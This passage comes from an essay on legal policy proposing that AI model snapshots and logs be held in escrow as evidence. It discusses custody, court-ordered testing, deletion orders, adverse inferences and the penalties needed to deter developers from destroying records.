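which is below the "more likely than not" standard of most civil cases. Courts do not multiply probabilities like this, and American judges often admit such evidence and let the jury decide how much it is worth. But three well-documented steps cannot make up for a fourth that nobody recorded.

A gap in custody does less damage after the snapshot's hash has been registered. If the drive goes missing for a weekend in June and its contents still match the March hash, nobody has altered them. Someone may have copied them, though, and comparing hashes would not detect that.

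Cen and colleagues report that the publishers suing OpenAI lost their search results on a machine OpenAI had provided, which made the information they had retrieved too "unreliable" to use as evidence. A neutral custodian with its own activity log could at least have established who caused the loss.

### When to open it

California lets people examine escrowed voting code in very few circumstances. A court can order an examination during an investigation or prosecution, and the order must name each person who may see the code, the person responsible for preventing tampering, and the time and place. The California Secretary of State can also audit the contents for cause, or step in when an escrow company fails to look after them.

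An AI rule could start from the same list. A court should be able to order a test for a lawsuit, and a regulator after a serious incident or when the public version does not match the registry. The developer should also be able to request one to defend itself. The custodian can check hashes at any time, since that does not involve running the model.

A complaint alone should be enough to preserve a snapshot, because preserving it costs little. Opening it carries more risk and should require a stronger case. But the person requesting access may then face the problem Cen and colleagues describe, of needing access to justify the request. To get around this, the custodian could run 50 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and tell the judge how many pairs received different decisions. This would give the judge some evidence for deciding whether to allow a full examination,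 without revealing anything about the weights to the person requesting access.

### Trade secrets, theft and private data

Slot-machine and voting-machine companies submit their software as a condition of doing business, even though they have trade secrets. Escrow would require something similar of AI developers, who will say that it endangers their own trade secrets. Nevada's testing laboratories must keep what they learn confidential. A laboratory employee who recently worked for a manufacturer must wait a year before testing any product they were involved with there.

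Testing on the custodian's premises gives an AI developer similar protection, because the expert takes away test results but not the model's weights. The custodian should also limit how many of the model's answers the expert can take, since a rival with enough of them could train another model to imitate the original.

Theft is a more serious objection when a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. Split keys and offline storage reduce the risk of keeping an extra copy but do not remove it. For the few models where even a small risk is too high, the encrypted copies could stay in a vault at the developer's secure site. The custodian would control the lock and the log, and send in the monthly random numbers. This protects the evidence less well because the developer could break into the vault, but it would be hard to explain a break-in as routine deletion.

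Logs contain other people's private information, and one lawsuit can affect many people who aren't party to it, as the order to keep ChatGPT's deleted conversations showed. The custodian should therefore store logs separately from weights and encrypt each month's logs with a different key. When the retention period ends, the keyholders destroy that month's key, which makes every copy of those logs unreadable. Cen and colleagues suggest that a developer could provide representative samples or controlled access to logs instead of a full set. A sample is adequate only if it comes from complete logs, so the developer has to preserve all the logs before selecting a sample.

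### Orders to delete a model

The law sometimes requires a company to destroy a model. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete whatever it had built from unlawfully obtained data, including algorithms. The FTC has since issued several similar orders. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, because a company must delete the whole model even if the unlawful data was a tiny part of the training data and added nothing to the model's value. Wilf-Townsend wants judges to consider how culpable the company was, how much hardship deletion would cause each side, and whether a narrower remedy would work.

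A company that immediately obeys an order to delete a model may destroy evidence that other people need. Suppose the FTC finds that a company trained a chatbot on stolen medical records. A patient who is suing may need to test whether the chatbot reveals her diagnosis, and the company may welcome an official reason to delete it. The judge may also need the chatbot, because it would be easier to weigh the factors that Wilf-Townsend proposes with evidence of how much the stolen records contributed, and some of that evidence can come only from running the model.

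FTC officials defend deletion as a way to stop companies from profiting from their misconduct. Keeping a sealed copy that the company cannot open is consistent with that aim. The company would delete every copy it controls and give its share of the key to the court's trustee. The trustee would notify people with related claims, and the keyholders would destroy the key once all those claims had ended. The FTC's usual wording has no such exception, so the order would have to include one.

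Sealing the snapshot is not enough when possessing the model is itself harmful, as it might be if the model can reproduce sexual images of real children. A court could then allow a short period of supervised testing, or none, before the custodian destroys the file. The hash, the custody record and any test results would remain, but nobody could use them to run the model again.

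## When should a missing or altered snapshot count against the developer?

Suppose a judge allows the rejected applicant's expert to test the March version of the hiring tool, but the custodian finds no usable copy. The company may never have deposited one, or the file may no longer match its registered hash. The judge must decide how strongly the missing or altered copy suggests that the tool was biased, and separately what the company should pay for the loss of evidence. A fire at a storage site, for example, may destroy the applicant's best evidence without giving any reason to think the tool was biased.

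### Why silence can reveal bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that withholding evidence can reveal what it contains. For example, ten companies might have hiring tools with gaps between men and women of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10. Each company knows its own gap and can prove it by opening a registered snapshot. If no company does so, a regulator will assume that each has the average gap, 0.055. The five companies with gaps of 0.05 or less therefore open their snapshots, because their actual gaps are smaller than the assumed one. The remaining five average 0.08, so the companies at 0.06 and 0.07 open theirs too. This continues until only the company at 0.10 is silent, and the regulator can infer its gap from its silence.

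The argument depends on the regulator knowing that every company has a snapshot. If we add ten companies with the same spread of gaps, all of which have lost their snapshots by accident, and the regulator can't tell which ones they are, silence will often be innocent. The four original companies with the worst gaps can then stay silent, and the regulator will estimate the gap of every silent company at about 0.064.

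Opening the snapshot must also place little burden on the developer. In the first example, the company at 0.09 improves the regulator's estimate by only 0.005 when it opens its snapshot, and may not think that worth the risk to its trade secrets. Testing on the custodian's premises reduces that risk. The registered hash meets a further condition by preventing a company from opening a better model and passing it off as the real one.

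### How much a missing snapshot proves

In this hypothetical example, one developer in five breaks a rule against biased tools, and rule-breakers lose the snapshot 60% of the time, deliberately or not. Out of 1,000 developers, 200 break the rule and 120 of those have no snapshot. The other 800 comply, and the table shows how the result changes with how often they lose theirs.

| Compliant developers that lose the snapshot | Compliant developers without one | Rule-breakers without one | Chance that a missing snapshot means a breach |
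|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 120 | 88% |
| 20% | 160 | 120 | 43% |

In general, if *b* is the share of developers that break the rule, *m* is how often they lose the snapshot, and *c* is how often compliant developers do, the chance is

*bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)*c*).

A missing snapshot is much stronger evidence when the developer had a clear duty to preserve it. Without a legal duty, many honest companies will overwrite old weights to tidy up. Cen and colleagues list retaining model versions and logs among the obligations that parties contest in AI cases. If a rule states which files a developer must deposit, when and with whom, few honest developers will fail to do it, especially since storage is cheap. The rule would probably change the behaviour of rule-breakers too, so the 60% figure might not hold. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more often rule-breakers lose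 the snapshot than honest developers do, which is 30 times in the 88% case and three times in the 43% case.

A judge can find that a duty to keep records existed even though no rule or notice stated it. In the WWE case, Laster held that by the end of August 2022 the executives should have expected litigation over the company's sale, partly because mergers so often lead to lawsuits. That was almost five months before a company lawyer told them to keep records about the sale. A court might reason similarly about a widely used hiring tool. But a duty that a judge identifies only afterwards adds less to the inference, because honest developers may not have known about it when they deleted their files.

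Even in the 43% case, a missing snapshot can support other evidence. Suppose the company's stored decisions are three times as likely if it broke the rule as if it followed it. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds of a breach rise from 120:160 to 360:160, a 69% chance.

If the snapshot exists but doesn't match its hash, the hashes of its one-gigabyte pieces show how much of it changed. A failing disk might damage a few of the 2,000 pieces of a trillion-weight model. Full retraining changes nearly all of them and leaves a working model, which a disk failure would not do. The company may still have deposited the wrong version by mistake, which is plausible if the file matches the registered February version. If it matches nothing in the register, the company has to explain where it came from.

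### What it takes to deter deletion

In a second hypothetical example, a developer has a snapshot that would prove a breach costing it $100 million. If it deletes the snapshot, nobody can prove the breach, but there is a 30% chance that the regulator notices the deletion. For deletion to be a bad bet, the penalty *S* must satisfy

0.3 × *S* > $100 million,

so it must exceed $333 million. If the snapshot had only a 60% chance of proving the breach, a penalty above $200 million would be enough.

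A public register could list every release and show whether the custodian still has a working copy. Everyone would then see that a snapshot was missing, so the penalty in the original example would only have to exceed $100 million.

An adverse inference alone is too weak. In *Detection Avoidance*, the legal scholar Sanchirico (2006) calls adverse inferences and shifted burdens of proof "piggyback" sanctions, because they punish a cover-up only by making the original penalty more likely. In one of his examples, the original penalty is $500,000, and getting caught covering up raises the chance of paying it from 50% to 90%, which adds only $200,000 to the expected penalty.

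An inference that guaranteed defeat would cost the developer in the example $100 million. With a 30% chance of detection, deleting the snapshot would have an expected cost of $30 million, while keeping it would cost $100 million. Even with the register, the inference would only make deletion as expensive as keeping the snapshot, so deliberate deletion also needs a separate fine.

A very large fine could partly weaken its own deterrent effect. Sanchirico argues that a heavier penalty for hiding evidence gives people who still hide it more reason to conceal that they did so. With a fine of $333 million, each percentage point the developer cuts from the chance of detection saves it $3.3 million on average. It might forge maintenance records to make the deletion look like a disk failure. If that halved the chance of detection to 15%, the fine would have to exceed $667 million to deter the deletion.

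Sanchirico would rely less on penalties and more on procedures that reduce what each extra effort at concealment achieves. Making concealment harder isn't enough, because people may respond by trying harder. With the register, the developer can't hide that a snapshot is missing, although it can still lie about the reason. Escrow goes further, because once the custodian has a tested copy, the developer gains nothing by deleting its own.

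Sanchirico points out that destroying documents is less useful to a company when its employees secretly keep copies to trade for leniency from prosecutors. Using this method for AI would be dangerous, because an employee's secret copy of a powerful model's weights would be a serious theft risk.

A penalty too small to prevent deletion can still discourage the original breach. If a rule-breaker that deletes its snapshot has a 30% chance of being caught, raising the fine from $200 million to $300 million raises its expected loss from $60 million to $90 million. Deletion is still cheaper than keeping the snapshot, but breaking the rule is less attractive. Sanchirico (2004) argues in *Evidence Tampering* that scholars give too little weight to this effect on everyday behaviour because they judge the rules of evidence mainly by whether trials uncover the truth. Moderate enforcement may be reasonable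 on that view, but it would not help the rejected applicant, who needs the snapshot itself.

*Evidence Tampering* also offers a reason why the law mostly punishes destruction close to a lawsuit. A manufacturer seldom knows years ahead which memo will hurt it, so it gains little by destroying memos early. It gains more as the trial approaches and the important evidence becomes clear. This reasoning does not apply well to AI models, because a developer knows on release day that the weights will matter in almost any dispute about how the model behaved, and so can benefit from deleting them early. A duty to preserve them that begins only when someone complains may therefore come too late.

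### Matching the response to the fault

One of the five available responses is to fail the audit, which means withholding approval. The auditor only has to show that it could not verify the developer's claims, not that the developer was at fault. In the report, the auditor should describe the claims as unverified without calling the model biased.

A rebuttable presumption makes the developer produce evidence about the disputed fact, but in US federal courts the claimant usually still has to persuade the judge or jury. If the court instead shifts the burden of proof, the developer loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. Laster shifted the burden in the WWE case because the executives had created the gap in the evidence and should bear the risk.

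American patent law shifts the burden of proof when the evidence is inside the accused company's factory. Once the owner of a patented manufacturing process makes an initial case, the company must prove that it made its product another way. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe this rule in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* and see AI training as similar, since only the developer has the records.

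A fine deters deletion but does not help a claimant prove their case. Suspending a release can protect the public, but it also harms customers who did nothing wrong. The table shows one way to match these responses to the cause of the loss.

| Cause | Audit | Lawsuit about the lost version | Fine | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident despite proper care | Unverified, with a new test of a registered version | No presumption, though both sides may explain the loss | None | Continues |
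| Negligence | Failed | Rebuttable presumption | Well above the cost of keeping a copy | Continues if the current version is in escrow |
| Intent | Failed | Developer bears the burden of proof | More than the developer could gain by deleting | Suspended until the custodian has tested copies of all versions in use |

Legislators would have to change American federal law before courts could presume that a snapshot lost or altered through negligence was unfavorable to the developer, because Rule 37(e) requires intent for that presumption. The EU's Product Liability Directive already allows a presumption against a defendant without proof of intent, but only when the defendant fails to disclose evidence it has.

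The developer knows the most about how it lost the snapshot, so the rule could start by assuming negligence. The developer could prove that the loss was accidental by showing that it kept two copies, passed its monthly checks and reported the loss promptly. The regulator or claimant would have to prove that the loss was intentional, for instance by showing that the developer deleted only the version under dispute.

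A presumption should cover only what the snapshot could have shown. In the WWE case, the shareholders had to plausibly explain how the lost messages could have mattered, and the executives then had to show that the loss did no harm. Similarly, if the rejected applicant wanted to test the March version for bias and the company lost it through negligence, the judge could presume that this version would have treated a man with the same application more favourably. The loss would not justify presuming that the company had also trained the tool on stolen data.

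Suspension should also depend on whether the missing version is the one running now. If the March version is missing but the current one is in escrow and has passed its tests, suspending the tool may punish the company without making anyone safer. If the current version is not in escrow, the regulator could set a short deadline for depositing it and suspend the tool if the company misses that deadline, whatever the reason.

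### Protecting an honest repair

These rules should not make a developer afraid to fix its model. Suppose the hiring company deposits its tool on 1 March, finds a bias on 10 April and releases a retrained version on 20 April. If the custodian had tested the March copy before the retraining, the law could give the company three protections:

1. No court or regulator may treat the retraining as tampering or draw an adverse inference from it.
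2. The company may release the repaired version immediately, as long as it registers and deposits that version too.
3. The regulator must take the prompt repair into account when it sets any penalty for the March version's bias.

In American federal courts, Rule 407 already prevents most repairs from being used as proof of fault. The deposit would also help protect the developer against a charge of destroying evidence.

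The protection would cover the act of changing the model. The applicant could still use the March version to prove her claim, and an auditor could run both versions on new cases to see whether the repair was genuine.

A company that repairs the tool before depositing the old version should not get this protection, because nobody can confirm that the deposit is the version people used. If the tool is causing immediate harm, the company can switch it off while the custodian makes the copy.

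Sanchirico describes how people in a crisis may have to choose between fixing the problem and covering it up. He quotes the US government's account of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Andersen's staff were under growing pressure to deal with Enron's accounting problems when the firm told them to make its document policy a priority. They deleted emails and other electronic documents at least three times as fast as usual. The Supreme Court later overturned the firm's conviction because the jury instructions were too broad. An AI developer that deposited its model on release day has much less to gain from a cover-up, so it has more reason to work on fixing the problem.

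### Small developers and public weights

The deterrence formula bases the fine on what the developer could gain, so a company with five employees would not face an absurd fine of more than $100 million. If a proven breach would cost the company $200,000 and the register makes every deletion visible, a fine slightly above $200,000 is enough.

A small company without specialist staff may lose files by mistake more often. If honest small companies lose 20% of their snapshots, a missing one is weak evidence of a breach. A shared escrow service could reduce that rate, and the custodian would be responsible for any loss after it had confirmed that the copy worked. A company that rents a model would deposit only its own prompts, filters and settings, and the model's developer would deposit the weights.

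Mukherjee and Chang address a similar objection to their proposal for copyright cases. They expect standard, certified ways of keeping records to reduce the cost for small developers. They also suggest that the present risk of ruinous lawsuits may discourage small firms more than a demanding but clear rule would. That is plausible, but such a rule would help only the small firms that can afford to follow it.

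Developers that publish their weights face a different risk, since anyone can retrain the model and offer the result under the original name. If the altered model causes harm, a mismatch with the registered hash helps the original developer by showing that somebody changed the model. Whoever offers the altered version to the public should have to deposit it. Someone who retrains a model for private use should not have to, so a missing snapshot would not be evidence against them.

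### When the presumption is wrong

Some developers will lose a snapshot innocently and still be presumed to have broken the rule. In the 88% case, 16 of the 136 developers without a snapshot had complied, or about one in eight. That share would be much higher in an industry where breaches were rare. If only one developer in 50 broke the rule and the loss rates stayed at 60% and 2%, only 38% of developers without a snapshot would have broken it. A regulator therefore can't apply one industry's figure to another.

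An innocent developer may also struggle to rebut the presumption, because the lost snapshot would have been its best evidence. The law should let the developer use other evidence instead. If the February and April versions both treat men and women alike, and the stored decisions show no change in March, a judge could reasonably reject the presumption, at least for a claim about overall approval rates.

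### Records that nobody creates

A developer can avoid having to delete evidence by never creating it. Sanchirico reports that the railway company Union Pacific, which faced lawsuits over accidents at crossings, told its claims investigators that "no useful purpose is served by extensively documenting evidence". People usually keep records to do their work, so avoiding them makes the work harder. A developer has to create a model's weights to run it, but can train it without keeping a full list of the data.

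Mukherjee and Chang describe "copyright laundering", a way that training itself could obscure the evidence. A developer trains one model on copyrighted books, filters recognisable passages out of its answers, and trains a second model on what is left. A third model may then learn from the second. Much of the last model's ability may come from the books, even though its training data contains none of them and its answers don't resemble them.

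They argue that spoliation sanctions cannot apply to laundering, because it is an earlier "design choice" that avoids creating stable evidence. This seems right when the developer has kept every file it made, since it has destroyed nothing.

Their solution borrows from a rule of American criminal procedure, under which courts exclude evidence that police obtained through an illegal search. It would work in five steps:

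1. A court finds that the training of the first model infringed copyright and was not fair use.
2. The claimant shows that a later model is "principally derived" from the first, for example because it started from the same weights or learned largely from the first model's answers.
3. The court presumes that the later model is tainted by the infringement.
4. The developer can rebut this by proving that the later model had a separate, lawful origin, or that it has removed the first model's influence. Its evidence could include hashed lists of training data, licences and a record of which checkpoint came from which.
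5. If the developer fails, the court chooses a proportionate remedy, such as a royalty or an order covering part of the model. It would order the model's destruction only in exceptional cases.

Mukherjee and Chang would put the full burden of proof on the developer at the fourth step, so a developer that kept no records would probably lose. That gives developers a strong reason to keep them. But the claimant still needs evidence for the first two steps, and may not get it if the first developer deleted its training data early. The proposal would also greatly change copyright law, where the test is normally whether the later work contains protected expression from the original. A developer that claims to have removed the first model's influence would have to prove it even though unlearning methods have done poorly in relearning tests.

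A duty to create records would be simpler. To register a release, the developer would have to list its training data and every earlier model whose weights or answers it had used. Anyone could see on release day if the list was missing, and the regulator could act without proving that the developer had destroyed anything. The developer could still submit a false list, but it would have signed a specific statement that investigators could check.

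The duty to keep records should apply only to models whose training begins after the rule takes effect, since a developer cannot go back and record earlier training. It should also exclude material that is impractical to keep, such as every calculation in a chip's memory. A court should not infer anything from missing records that even a careful developer would not have.
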